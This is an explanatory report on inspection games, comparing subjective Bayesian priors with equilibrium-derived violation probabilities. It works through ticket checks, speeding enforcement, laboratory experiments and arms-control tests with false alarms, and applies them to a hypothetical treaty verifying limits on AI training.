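# Endogenous violation probabilities in inspection games versus subjective priors

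## The question an inspector faces, and the terms needed to discuss it

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a conflict between an inspector, who checks compliance with a rule, and an inspectee, who has to keep the rule but may gain by breaking it. The first serious models date from the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned studies of how to verify disarmament. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) applies later versions to nuclear safeguards and to ticket checks on Munich's trains. The models offer one answer to a problem that statisticians and intelligence analysts also work on, which is how likely the other side is to be cheating and what an inspector who cannot tell should do.

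Suppose two states have agreed to stop training AI models above a certain size. An inspector working for one of them sees meter readings that show a data centre in the other drawing far more electricity than its declared chips should need. A secret training run would explain the readings, but so would a faulty meter, a failing cooling system or a mistake in the declaration. The inspector can wait, or she can challenge, which means acting on the suspicion by accusing the other state, demanding access or ending her own side's restraint.

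The treaty in this report is hypothetical, but people have drawn up plans for one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause work on the most capable models in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips, and training would take place only in audited clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that a challenge might consist of international search warrants for buildings, files and computers, perhaps approved by a judge accepted by the host country.

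Both mistakes are serious. A false accusation could wreck an agreement that the other side was keeping. Waiting uses up what Gan calls the response window, the time in which a country can still answer a secret advance.

### Evidence and odds

The inspector's prior is the probability she assigned to a violation by the other state before the electricity reading came in, and her posterior is the probability she assigns after taking the reading into account. The likelihood ratio, which connects the two, is how many times more probable the reading is if the state is violating than if it is complying.

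The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability of a thing divided by the probability of its opposite, so that 25% becomes 1 to 3. Bayes' rule in odds form is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, illustrates the rule with a snow forecast. In a town where it snows on a quarter of New Year's Days, the prior odds of snow are 1 to 3. Weather data from 25 December lead the meteorologist to raise her forecast to 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The odds have tripled, so the data have a likelihood ratio of 3.

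The strength of a clue depends on the ratio between how often it appears in harmful cases and how often it appears in harmless ones. As Kaplow points out, a clue that appears in just 1 of 100 harmful cases is still strong evidence of harm if it appears in 1 of 1,000 harmless ones. A clue that appears in 1 of 5 harmful cases and 4 of 5 harmless ones is evidence of innocence. The data centre's inspector therefore has to know how much more often secret training runs produce a high power reading than all the innocent causes do, not just that such runs use a lot of power.

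"Innocent" can include hostile behaviour that stops short of a violation. Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's trials of the method, gives an example in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. A large power has been threatening a small neighbour and now moves troops to the border. An analyst may already have concluded that the large power, if it does not invade, will at least bully its neighbour as hard as it can. Troop movements are about as likely under that hypothesis as under invasion, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The evidence therefore barely changes the analyst's estimate, even though the movement looks like a plain sign of invasion in hindsight.

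A high likelihood ratio can still leave a low posterior probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes a defendant whose blood matches a stain at the scene, where 5% of unconnected people would match by coincidence. If the true source is certain to match, the likelihood ratio is 20. If the prior probability that the defendant left the stain was 1%, the posterior is only about 17%. Overlooking the prior is the base-rate fallacy, which is easy to commit when the evidence is vivid.

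### When a suspicion justifies a challenge

A posterior does not yet say what to do. Write p for the posterior probability of a violation, C for the cost of a wrong challenge, and L for the loss that a right challenge avoids. Challenging costs C if the other side was complying, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Waiting forgoes L if the other side was violating, so its expected cost is p × L. Challenging is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

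challenge when p / (1 − p) > C / L

The left-hand side is the posterior odds of a violation. An inspector who would lose ten times as much by missing a violation as by making a false accusation should therefore challenge even when those odds are just over 1 to 10 and the inspector still believes the other side is probably innocent.

In an invented example, a coastguard protects a closed fishing ground, and one night a trawler's tracking signal disappears for some hours. Six in ten illegal trips show such a gap because skippers switch off the transmitter, and one in ten lawful trips shows one because transmitters break. If the coastguard treats a gap as an alarm, its false alarm probability (alpha) is 10%, and its non-detection probability (beta), the share of illegal trips that leave no gap, is 40%. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is (1 − beta)/alpha, here 0.6/0.1, or 6.

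Suppose the coastguard believes that 4% of trips are illegal. Its prior odds are 1 to 24, and the gap raises them to 1 to 4, a posterior probability of 20%. A pointless boarding costs €3,000 and a justified one saves €9,000, so boarding is worthwhile only if the odds exceed 1 to 3. The coastguard should leave the trawler alone, because boarding has an expected cost of €2,400 and waiting has one of €1,800.

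The rule also gives the break-even prior, at which boarding and waiting are equally good. With a ratio of 6 and a threshold of 1 to 3, the break-even prior odds are 1 to 18, a probability of about 5.3%. A coastguard that starts from 4% should wait and one that starts from 6% should board, though it would take a great many boardings to find out which figure was right. If officers' estimates differ but all lie above 10%, they can agree to board without settling on one figure.

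### Forecasting snow and forecasting an opponent

The prior for snow comes from weather records. For a single act by a single person there are often no such records, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most scholars who apply probability to trials treat the prior as a degree of belief constrained by the evidence. They rely on frequencies where these exist and otherwise on common sense and experience. In the CIA trials, once the work was under way, the analysts judged only likelihood ratios, and a machine updated the odds from one report to the next. The machine still needed initial odds, and Zlotnick writes that "there is no escaping some starting estimate."

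An opponent poses a difficulty beyond missing records, because an opponent reacts to what others do. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, compares a person without an umbrella who is deciding whether to go out with a driver in a hurry who is deciding whether to speed. Staying at home does not change the chance of rain, but the police patrol more when people speed and less when they don't. A driver who weights each outcome by a fixed probability of a patrol, and picks the option with the better average, is treating the police like the weather. Tsebelis calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who found a footprint and began to fortify his house.

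Zlotnick had encountered the same problem in practice. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned several times against placing strategic missiles in Cuba. Someone applying Bayes' rule mechanically would reason that a president is more likely to give such warnings if missiles are on their way, and would raise the odds of missiles. Kennedy presumably hoped to lower them. His warnings were one of the causes of Soviet policy, and an analyst who treated them as an effect of it would adjust the odds in the wrong direction. An inspector's visits, threats and published procedures likewise influence the behavior of the inspected party.

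Game theory is the standard tool for such situations. A game here is any situation in which each party's result depends on the other party's choice as well as its own. A party's best response is the choice that serves it best given what the other does. In Tsebelis's example, no pair of fixed choices is stable because the best responses form a cycle. If the police patrol, drivers slow down; if drivers slow down, the police go home; if the police go home, drivers speed; and if drivers speed, the police come back.

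A pair of randomised strategies can be stable, with the police patrolling on some fraction of days and drivers speeding on some fraction of trips. The pair is a mixed equilibrium if neither side could gain by changing its own fraction while the other's stayed the same. Each side's fraction must leave the other indifferent between its options, since a side that strictly preferred one option would stop randomising.

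The inspectee can sometimes interfere with the evidence as well. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) notes that an ordinary statistical test becomes a game once an inspectee can manipulate the data to hide an illegal act. For example, a state that knows inspectors read its electricity meters can spread a training run over several sites. The likelihood ratio for careless violators then does not apply to that state.

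### Three ways to treat the missing number

Bayesian analysis takes the prior as given. The inspector states a prior probability of violation, updates it on the evidence and applies the cost rule. If nobody can defend that prior, the decision isn't fully defensible either, unless every plausible prior would lead to the same decision.

Minimax analysis is an attempt to choose an action without a prior. A minimax rule minimizes the largest expected loss across all possible states of the world. A minimax regret rule minimizes the largest expected shortfall from the best action available in each state.

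Equilibrium analysis derives the violation probability from both sides' payoffs. This probability is how often an inspectee who understands the inspector's position would choose to cheat.

The coastguard example shows how much extra boarding the second treatment requires. If the coastguard boards only after a gap, its expected loss is €300 on a lawful trip (a one-in-ten chance of wasting €3,000) and €3,600 on an illegal one (a four-in-ten chance of missing €9,000). To reduce the larger loss, it must also board some trawlers that show no gap. The two losses become equal, at about €1,710, when it boards 52% of these trawlers. A Bayesian who believed that 43% of trips were illegal would also be willing to follow this policy. That belief is called the least favourable prior because even the best rule has a higher expected loss under it than under any other prior. The minimax rule therefore still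 implies a prior, one determined by this property whether or not anyone believes it.

In this example, minimax regret gives the same rule as plain minimax because the right action in each state costs nothing. If every illegal trip did €20,000 of damage that no boarding could undo, violation would be the worst case whatever the coastguard did, and plain minimax would require boarding every trawler. Minimax regret would exclude the €20,000, since no action could have saved it, and the boarding rate would stay at 52%.

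### Whether the inspector has announced her rule

The third treatment gives two quite different answers, depending on whether the inspectee knows the inspector's strategy in advance and can rely on it.

In the unannounced case, a mixed equilibrium requires the inspectee to cheat at a rate that leaves the inspector indifferent, so the inspector's payoffs and error rates determine that rate. For the coastguard it is 5.3%, the same as the break-even prior, provided that boarding after every gap would make cheating unprofitable. If skippers cheated less often, the coastguard would not board, and cheating would be profitable. If they cheated more often, the coastguard would board after every gap, and they would stop. Neither the skipper's profit from illegal fish nor anyone's opinion of skippers enters the calculation. Avenhaus obtains a result of the same form for arms inspections with false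 alarms.

In the announced case, which game theorists call inspector leadership, the inspector publishes her strategy first and has to follow it. This obligation is called commitment. The inspectee knows that she will not change her strategy later, even if she would like to, so the violation probability depends on what she announces. In Avenhaus's version, the inspector always verifies and announces a false alarm probability. A test with a higher false alarm probability misses fewer violations, and once the announced probability reaches a certain level, the inspectee complies.

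Tsebelis appears to disagree. He writes that the equilibrium stays the same even if the police choose their patrol rate first, because a rate above the equilibrium one would stop all speeding, and the police would then want to patrol less. This argument holds only if the police are still free to lower their rate. Avenhaus has in mind police who have bound themselves to a rate, and in that case Avenhaus's result seems right.

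When an inspector announces a rule, it makes little sense to ask for the prior probability of a violation before choosing the rule, because the rule helps determine that probability. Kaplow similarly argues that when a court's standard of proof is meant to influence how people behave beforehand, prior probabilities are not central to choosing the best standard and may be irrelevant.

The coastguard can cut its expected loss from about €470 a trip to €300 if it commits to boarding after every gap and skippers respond by staying out of the closed ground. But every boarding is then a false alarm, and the officers will know it. They could save €3,000 each time by turning back, and if skippers come to expect that, the announcement will no longer deter them.

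## Ticket checks and speeding fines: how an equilibrium sets the violation rate

In July 1997 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a Munich newspaper, reported the city treasurer's complaint that fines from ticket inspections on public transport covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus uses the complaint to introduce the simplest kind of inspection game. If the whole city had only one inspector, many passengers would travel free and the inspector would collect a lot in fines. If inspectors checked everybody, everybody would pay and there would be no fines. The best rate of checking is somewhere in between, and it depends on how many passengers dodge the fare, which in turn depends on the rate of checking.

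Ticket checks are easier to analyse than the coastguard's boardings because an inspector who asks for a ticket learns at once, and without false alarms, whether the passenger has paid.

### The Munich game

The fare is f, the fine is b, and checking one passenger costs e, where b is larger than both f and e. A passenger who buys a ticket loses f whether or not an inspector comes. A dodger loses b if an inspector comes and nothing otherwise. The transport network receives whatever the passenger pays, minus e if it checks.

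| | Passenger pays | Passenger dodges |
|---|---|---|
| Network checks | network f − e, passenger −f | network b − e, passenger −b |
| Network does not check | network f, passenger −f | network 0, passenger 0 |

The best responses cycle, as they did for the police and the drivers, so the only equilibrium is mixed. Each side's rate must leave the other side indifferent.

Take the passenger first. Paying costs f for certain. Dodging costs b on the share of trips that the network checks, so its average cost is the check rate times b. The passenger is indifferent when the two are equal:

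check rate × b = f, so check rate = f / b

Now take the network. A check costs e, and it brings in b if the passenger turns out to be a dodger. The fare does not enter, because an honest passenger pays it with or without a check and a dodger never pays it. The network is therefore indifferent when:

evasion rate × b = e, so evasion rate = e / b

With an invented fare of €2, a fine of €40 and a cost of €1 per check, the network checks 5% of passengers and 2.5% of passengers dodge the fare. Dodging saves nothing on average, since a 5% chance of a €40 fine costs the same €2 as a ticket.

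Suppose the fare rises to €3. More people dodge at first, because a 5% chance of a €40 fine now costs less on average than a ticket. With more dodgers, a check brings in more than the €1 it costs, so the network sends out more inspectors. This continues until the network checks 7.5% of passengers, which makes dodging cost €3 on average. The evasion rate returns to 2.5% because the fine and the cost of a check haven't changed, so the higher fare ends up changing only the amount of checking.

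As with the coastguard, the equilibrium violation rate is also the inspector's break-even prior. A Bayesian inspector would need to estimate the rate from records or from her opinion of passengers, whereas a game theorist can calculate it from the network's accounts.

### How the real figures compared

According to Avenhaus, the actual figures for Munich approximately satisfied the formula for the check rate. This supports the equilibrium model less than it seems to, because a manager who knew nothing about equilibria and only wanted to make dodging unprofitable would also have chosen a check rate of about f/b.

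The formula for the evasion rate was less accurate. If a share e/b of passengers dodge, the average check brings in e in fines, so the fines cover the cost of the inspectors however many there are. In Munich the fines covered half that cost, so the inspectors must have been catching dodgers at about half the predicted rate. With the invented figures, that would be 1.25 dodgers per 100 passengers checked instead of the predicted 2.5.

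Avenhaus suggests two reasons for the gap between the predicted and recorded evasion rates. The checks were not truly random, since habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors and got away before anyone could ask for a ticket. The inspectors also took too little account of differences in how often, when and for how long passengers travel. He has also modelled passengers who forget their monthly passes, and finds that they make little difference. If he is right about the habitual dodgers, true evasion may have been close to the prediction or even above it, because the treasurer's figures count only the dodgers whom inspectors caught. Any inspector who checks a predicted violation rate has this problem, and it gets worse as inspectees get better at hiding violations.

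### Tsebelis's theorem

Tsebelis gives the general version of the game. He accused a large body of work on crime of the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, the mistake of treating an opponent like the weather. The economist Gary Becker and his followers had assumed that a would-be offender weighs the gain from a crime against a given chance of punishment, so a larger punishment should reduce crime. In Tsebelis's model, the police adjust their patrols in response.

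In words, his formula for the violation rate is:

violation rate = waste / (waste + gain)

The waste is what the police lose by patrolling when drivers obey the limit. The gain is how much better off they are for patrolling, rather than staying at the station, when drivers speed. The patrol rate has the same form:

patrol rate = temptation / (temptation + loss)

The temptation is what a driver gains by speeding when no police are around, and the loss is how much worse off speeding leaves him when they are. Munich is a special case in which the waste is e and the gain is b − e. These add up to b, so the formula gives e/b.

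The first formula uses only the police's payoffs, and the second uses only the driver's. If a wasted patrol costs the police €10 and a useful one gains them €40, then 20% of drivers speed. If speeding unseen is worth €5 to a driver and getting caught costs him €45, then the police patrol 10% of the time. Suppose the legislature raises the fine so that getting caught costs €95. The patrol rate falls to 5%, and 20% of drivers still speed.

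Tsebelis's best-known result is that a higher penalty leaves the equilibrium frequency of violations unchanged and lowers the frequency of enforcement. He allows that drivers slow down when the fine first goes up, but the police then notice that their patrols catch hardly anybody and cut them back, and the drivers speed up again. He proves the same for rewards. Welfare payments that make honest life more attractive reduce policing and leave crime unchanged. Reducing violations requires changing the payoffs of the police, for example by making patrols cheaper.

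Tsebelis saw some support for his argument in the field studies of his day. In a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences, the criminologist Daniel Nagin had concluded that the evidence was too poor to confirm that punishment deters crime. This supports Tsebelis only slightly, because poor data would lead to the same conclusion whether or not punishment deters.

He also applies the argument to economic sanctions between countries. If a sanction would hurt the target less than the forbidden policy benefits it, the target always goes ahead and the other country does not impose the sanction. If the sanction would hurt more, the game has only a mixed equilibrium, and a harsher sanction does not make the target choose the forbidden policy less often.

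### When a larger fine does reduce violations

In the Munich example, the fine does change the evasion rate. If the network doubles the fine from €40 to €80, the check rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, as Tsebelis would expect, but the evasion rate also falls, from 2.5% to 1.25%. This doesn't contradict Tsebelis's theorem, which applies when only the offender's payoff changes. Here the network keeps the fines, so a larger fine also raises the inspector's payoff from catching a dodger.

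Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, argue that it is a mistake to hold the enforcer's payoff fixed when the penalty changes. In their example of tax evasion, a revenue agency that audits an evader recovers the tax due plus a fine, and the equilibrium evasion rate is the cost of an audit divided by the tax plus the fine. If the tax is €1,000, the fine €500 and an audit costs €300, then 20% of taxpayers evade. Raising the fine to €1,000 lowers the rate to 15%. They think offenders' and enforcers' payoffs are linked in this way for crime generally, so harsher penalties do deter.

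Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, also let the inspector keep the fine, and they allow for inspections that miss violations. The inspector loses as much from an undetected violation as the violator gains. The violation rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the product of its chance of catching a violator and the sum of the criminal profit and the fine. For example, if an inspection costs €10 and catches a violator half the time, the profit is €20 and the fine is €80, then the violation rate is 20%. If the profit rises to €70, the rate falls to about 13%, because the inspector has more to lose and inspects 93% of the time instead of 40%. An analyst who used this equilibrium to estimate an opponent's behaviour would have to think him less likely to cheat the more he had to gain.

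The effect of a penalty on violations depends on who receives or pays for it, so Chiarini and Marzano's general claim goes too far, although they are right about taxes and train fares. Prison costs the state money, and sanctions usually reduce the trade of the country that imposes them. In the speeding example, suppose that a harsher penalty means a longer trial, which lowers the gain from each useful patrol from €40 to €25. The violation rate then rises from 20% to about 29%. By the same logic, a treaty leads to more cheating if its punishments would be expensive for the inspecting state to carry out.

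### Repetition and crowds

A year after Tsebelis's article, the same journal published *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), in which two political scientists criticize the article and Tsebelis replies. William Bianco objects that the police and the public meet repeatedly, so the model should be a repeated game. Peter Ordeshook objects that two-person games are not enough and accuses Tsebelis of technical errors.

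In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) explain how higher penalties might reduce crime when the same offender and inspector meet repeatedly. The offender can offer to commit no crimes as long as the inspector does not inspect. This deal spares him punishment and her the cost of inspecting, and neither wants to break it if they expect to meet often enough. Higher penalties make such deals easier to sustain. Rauhut and Junker agree with Tsebelis that this is unrealistic except in small towns, where a few police officers deal with a few inhabitants.

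The objection has more force for two states with a treaty, which are rather like a small town, than for motorists. Even so, the deal needs two things that the simple games lack. First, the inspectee must have something to lose if the deal breaks down. A Munich passenger has nothing to lose, because he can dodge once, keep his €2, and go back to paying a fare that costs him the same with or without inspectors on the train. A state that dislikes having foreigners in its laboratories does lose something when inspections resume. Second, the inspector must be able to find out about the cheating after she has stopped inspecting. If only inspections would reveal the violation, the threat to resume them won't deter it.

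Tsebelis had anticipated part of Ordeshook's objection in the original article. His result does not require the public to act as a single player. The same violation rate results if thousands of drivers each compare how speeding and obeying have turned out for them and switch to whichever did better. The result also holds with more kinds of crime and patrol. As long as no pair of fixed choices is stable, a change in one side's payoffs either alters which options that side mixes or shifts only the other side's rates. These arguments apply better to crowds of drivers than to third parties with their own aims, such as a parliament that sets fines for a police force it does not run, or an ally who would have to join in the sanctions.

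### Why anyone would randomise

In the mixed equilibrium, a passenger who expects a check on 5% of trips loses €2 on average whether he pays or dodges. He therefore has no reason to dodge at all, let alone on exactly 2.5% of trips. He seems to do so only to keep the network indifferent about checking, which doesn't matter to him. Chiarini and Marzano make the same objection about tax evaders and conclude that it is misleading to describe either side as randomising.

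In 1973 the game theorist John Harsanyi proposed an explanation of randomised behaviour that is now known as purification. He supposed that each player has small private reasons for preferring one action to another, which the opponent cannot see. One passenger would be mortified if an inspector caught him, while another enjoys the risk. Each passenger acts on a definite preference, but the choice looks random to anyone who cannot see the reasons for it.

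Using the Munich figures, suppose each passenger has an extra private cost of dodging, spread evenly between −10 and 10 cents, where a negative cost is a pleasure. Suppose the cost of a check also varies evenly, between €0.90 and €1.10, depending on how crowded the train is, which only the inspector knows. A passenger dodges if the expected fine plus his private cost is less than €2. An inspector checks if the expected fine is more than her cost on that train. Both conditions hold when the network checks 5.24% of passengers and 2.28% dodge, and practically nobody is indifferent. If both spreads are ten times narrower, the rates become 5.02% and 2.48%. As the private differences shrink to zero, the rates approach the 5% and 2.5% of the mixed equilibrium.

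Chiarini and Marzano's illustration is less successful. They give each side two equally likely types, one inclined to evade and one not, so half of all taxpayers evade. This can match the mixed equilibrium only if the equilibrium evasion rate is one half. Harsanyi's argument requires a continuous spread of private reasons, so that the cutoff between evaders and payers can fall at the point that produces the equilibrium rate.

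Purification matters for a treaty because the inspector faces a single state, which either trains a secret model or does not. The equilibrium violation probability therefore can't be a share of a population, as the 2.5% of passengers in Munich can. On Harsanyi's reading, it is the probability that the inspector should assign to a violation when she knows the state's payoffs only roughly, so it can serve as her prior.

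When private differences are small, the purified rates are almost the same as the mixed ones, so the argument doesn't show that penalties deter. When the differences are large enough, however, a higher penalty can reduce crime even if police and drivers are perfectly rational. Suppose that catching a speeder is worth €50 to the police before costs, and that the cost of a patrol varies evenly between €5 and €15 from road to road. A higher fine then lowers the patrol rate needed to deter speeding, say from 80% to 20%. To patrol 80% of the time, the police must cover roads that cost up to €13, which is worthwhile only if at least 26% of drivers speed. To patrol 20% of the time, they need only cover roads that cost up to €7, which is worthwhile if 14% speed. If every patrol cost €10, the speeding rate would be 20% both before and after the fine rose.

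### Laboratory tests

Rauhut and Junker tested the theorem on 196 people in a computer laboratory at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money by answering quiz questions. The computer then made half of them inspectees and half inspectors for the rest of the session. In each of 30 rounds, it sorted them into new anonymous groups of two inspectees and two inspectors. An inspectee could steal from the other inspectee, gaining 5 points and costing the victim 10. Each inspector watched one inspectee. An inspection cost the inspector 5 points and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. A caught thief lost 6 points in low-penalty rounds and 25 in high-penalty rounds. In one experiment the penalty went up after 15 rounds, and in another it went down.

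The inspector's reward was the same under both penalties, so this is Tsebelis's game and not Munich's. The equilibrium theft rate was 5/10, or 50%, under both penalties. The equilibrium inspection rate was 5/6, or 83%, under the low penalty and 5/25, or 20%, under the high one. The observed ranges in the table cover the middle half of the 15 round averages.

| | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
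|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty raised: 6 points at first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| Penalty raised: 25 points afterwards | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| Penalty lowered: 25 points at first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| Penalty lowered: 6 points afterwards | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |

Theft was about 20 percentage points lower under the high penalty, whichever penalty came first. Inspections also fell when the penalty was high, as Tsebelis predicted, but by much less than they should have. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) reports the same pattern, also for 196 subjects and probably from the same sessions. It adds that people learn only slowly in this situation.

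Many participants did not maximize their expected points. In the first experiment, under the high penalty, inspectors checked about 35% of the time, so a theft gained 5 points but carried an expected penalty of nearly 9. About 40% of inspectees stole anyway. Under the low penalty, the expected penalty was about 3 points, yet about 40% did not steal.

Rauhut and Junker explain this by bounded rationality, meaning that people reason about each other only up to a point. They simulated players who remember how often their opponents have stolen or inspected and respond to the average. When these players made no random errors, their average rates of stealing and inspecting over 1,000 rounds came close to the equilibrium. This supports Tsebelis's claim that his result does not need very clever players. The simulation resembled the real participants only when the players' decisions were about half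 calculation and half random error. Rauhut and Junker therefore conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not fully rational.

The data do not establish that conclusion, because large private differences between rational players would also make theft fall as the penalty rises, as the example of varying patrol costs shows. Some participants may have disliked stealing, and others may have enjoyed catching thieves. A simulation that adds noise to every decision cannot be used to distinguish such tastes from mistakes.

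In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) tested the other half of the theory on 200 people. A larger reward for inspectors should reduce theft and leave the inspection rate unchanged. Theft did fall, but inspections also rose. The two sets of experiments agree quite well. People respond to their opponents' incentives, as game theory predicts, but they also respond to their own, as Becker assumed and contrary to the equilibrium prediction.

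Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, compared fines for people who break a standard with bonuses for people who keep it. In their version of the game, standard theory predicts that fines reduce violations and bonuses increase them. Bonuses should increase violations because the inspector has to pay one whenever she finds that someone has complied, so violations must be more common for inspecting to be worthwhile. In the experiment, fines did deter violations. This is not evidence against Tsebelis, because the theory predicts deterrence in that game, as it does in Munich.

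The most recent experiment tested what people infer from a penalty about the probability of detection. For *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) recruited 675 people in the summer of 2025 to play an online game once, in groups of three. One member could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross. Another, the enforcer, chose the probability of detection, from 25% to 85%, with higher probabilities costing more. The penalty ranged from 100 to 1,900 points. Depending on the version of the game, the third member set it, the enforcer set it or the computer drew it at random. The member who could take the points knew the penalty but not the probability of detection, and was paid for guessing that probability correctly.

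When a person had chosen the penalty, enforcers chose higher detection probabilities for higher penalties, the opposite of what the police do in Tsebelis's model. When the computer had drawn the penalty, it did not affect their choice. In every version, takers on average expected the same chance of detection whether the penalty was small or large.

The enforcers in this experiment earned nothing for catching a taker, so those who paid for more detection presumably cared about the charity or about doing the job properly. The experiment therefore does not test the equilibrium, but it does bear on a step in Tsebelis's argument. For violations to return to their old level after a penalty goes up, offenders have to realise that enforcement has slackened. Drivers can learn this over months of seeing fewer patrol cars, but the players, who had only one round and could not see the enforcement, did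 not work it out from the penalty.

### From the laboratory to a treaty

It is hard to say how much of this carries over to states. A government has more at stake than the few euros the Leipzig participants played for, and it can pay people to analyze the game for months, so it might come closer to the equilibrium than a student would. But the Leipzig participants had 15 rounds under each penalty in which to learn, and the simulated players had 1,000. A state considering a secret training run may face the decision only once, against an inspector whose costs it can only guess. The participants in the one-shot game, about two thirds of them students, were in a similar position.

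The experiments are stronger evidence against a fixed violation rate than for any particular replacement. If people who could watch their opponents for 15 rounds still responded to their own penalties, an inspector would be rash to assume that a harsher sanction has no effect on a foreign government. But she can't apply the 20-point fall in theft seen in Leipzig to a treaty, because the size of the fall depends on preferences and errors that may be quite different in a government.

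The inspector can calculate the equilibrium violation probability from her own costs and gains, but the result is correct only if the other state also knows them and expects her to act on them. In Munich, fare dodgers could at least learn the fine from a notice in the carriage.

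## Arms inspections with false alarms: what an alarm means when the other side adapts

Arms inspectors, unlike ticket inspectors, usually rely on signals that can mislead them, such as a tremor that might be a secret nuclear test or a small earthquake. The first inspection games dealt with such tremors. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, recalls that in the early 1960s, nuclear test ban talks were nearing deadlock over on-site inspections. The Americans demanded seven a year and the Soviet Union offered three, so both sides wanted to know how much one inspection was worth.

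Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, modeled an inspector who has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer series of events, while the other side chooses when to cheat. In 1963 Morton Davis and Harold Kuhn studied the probability of test-ban violations for the US arms control agency. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, analyzed how the game changes if the inspector can announce her strategy in advance.

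In Dresher's game, a visit always reveals a violation and never produces a false alarm. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament*, note that the test-ban studies generally paid less attention to measurement errors than to game theory. Later work, prompted by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, took these errors into account.

### A test that can be wrong

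Avenhaus gives a compact version of the game with errors. A state has promised to obey a treaty, and an inspector's test sometimes raises a false alarm and sometimes misses a violation. The letters below have different meanings from those in the Munich game, where they stood for fares and fines, and the numbers are invented.

| | Inspector | State |
|---|---|---|
| State complies, no alarm | 0 | 0 |
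| State complies, false alarm | loses e = 1 | loses f = 0.5 |
| State violates, test detects it | loses a = 3 | loses b = 3 |
| State violates, test misses it | loses c = 12 | gains d = 1 |

The inspector loses something even when she detects a violation, because she would have preferred the treaty to work. Avenhaus lets her choose whether to verify and leaves out the cost of running the test. Ignoring a test's alarms has the same results as not testing, so she can also be modeled as always running the test and choosing whether to act on an alarm.

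Let the false alarm probability (alpha) be 5% and the non-detection probability (beta) 20%. If the inspector acted on every alarm, the state would comply, because it would lose an average of 2.2 by violating and only 0.025 by complying. But if the state is sure to comply, the inspector loses 0.05 per test by acting on alarms and achieves nothing. She would rather ignore them, and then the state would violate.

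False alarms make this arrangement unstable. If the test never gave a false alarm, the inspector could keep verifying a compliant state without losing anything, and the state would keep complying.

To find the mixed equilibrium, write v for the violation probability. Acting on alarms costs the inspector e when the state complies and the test gives a false alarm, which happens with probability (1 − v) × alpha. It saves her c − a when the state violates and the test detects it, which happens with probability v × (1 − beta). She is indifferent when the expected cost equals the expected saving:

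(1 − v) × alpha × e = v × (1 − beta) × (c − a)

Rearranging gives the odds of a violation:

v / (1 − v) = (e × alpha) / ((c − a) × (1 − beta))

With the numbers above, this is 0.05/7.2, or odds of 1 to 144. The state violates with a probability of 0.69%.

The state's indifference determines how often the inspector acts. Write r for the share of alarms she acts on. Compliance costs the state r × alpha × f. A violation gains it d, except that with probability r × (1 − beta) the inspector detects it and acts, and the state loses b instead. Setting the two results equal gives:

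r = d / ((b + d) × (1 − beta) − alpha × f)

Here r is 1/3.175, so the inspector acts on 31.5% of alarms. As in Tsebelis's speeding game, the state's gains and losses affect only how often the inspector acts, provided that acting on every alarm would deter the state. With these payoffs, it would deter the state only if the test misses fewer than about 74% of violations.

### Better tests and equally doubtful alarms

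An alarm from this test has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.05, or 16. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 144 by 16 gives posterior odds of 1 to 9, so the probability of a violation after an alarm is 10%.

Suppose engineers cut the false alarm probability from 5% to 1%, which raises the likelihood ratio of an alarm to 80. The state adapts to the better test by violating less often, and the odds of a violation fall to 1 to 720, a probability of 0.14%. Multiplying by 80 gives the odds after an alarm, which are again 1 to 9, or a 10% chance of a violation. An inspector who kept her old prior of 0.69% would put that chance at 36%.

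The result doesn't depend on the numbers. Multiplying the equilibrium odds by the likelihood ratio cancels both error rates:

posterior odds after an alarm = ((1 − beta) / alpha) × (e × alpha) / ((c − a) × (1 − beta)) = e / (c − a)

The 10% is the threshold in the cost rule for challenges, since a wrong challenge costs e and a right one saves c − a. It therefore depends only on the inspector's costs, and she could calculate it before anyone built the test.

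The table compares three tests over 10,000 uses each. In every row, nine alarms in ten are false.

| Test | Violation probability | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false alarms, 80% detection | 0.69% | 55 | 497 | 31.5% |
| 1% false alarms, 80% detection | 0.14% | 11 | 100 | 31.3% |
| 5% false alarms, 95% detection | 0.58% | 55 | 497 | 26.5% |

The formula also implies that alarms about more dangerous violations are less likely to be true. If the inspector's loss from an undetected violation were 30 instead of 12, only 3.6% of alarms would be true, but acting on each one would be just as worthwhile.

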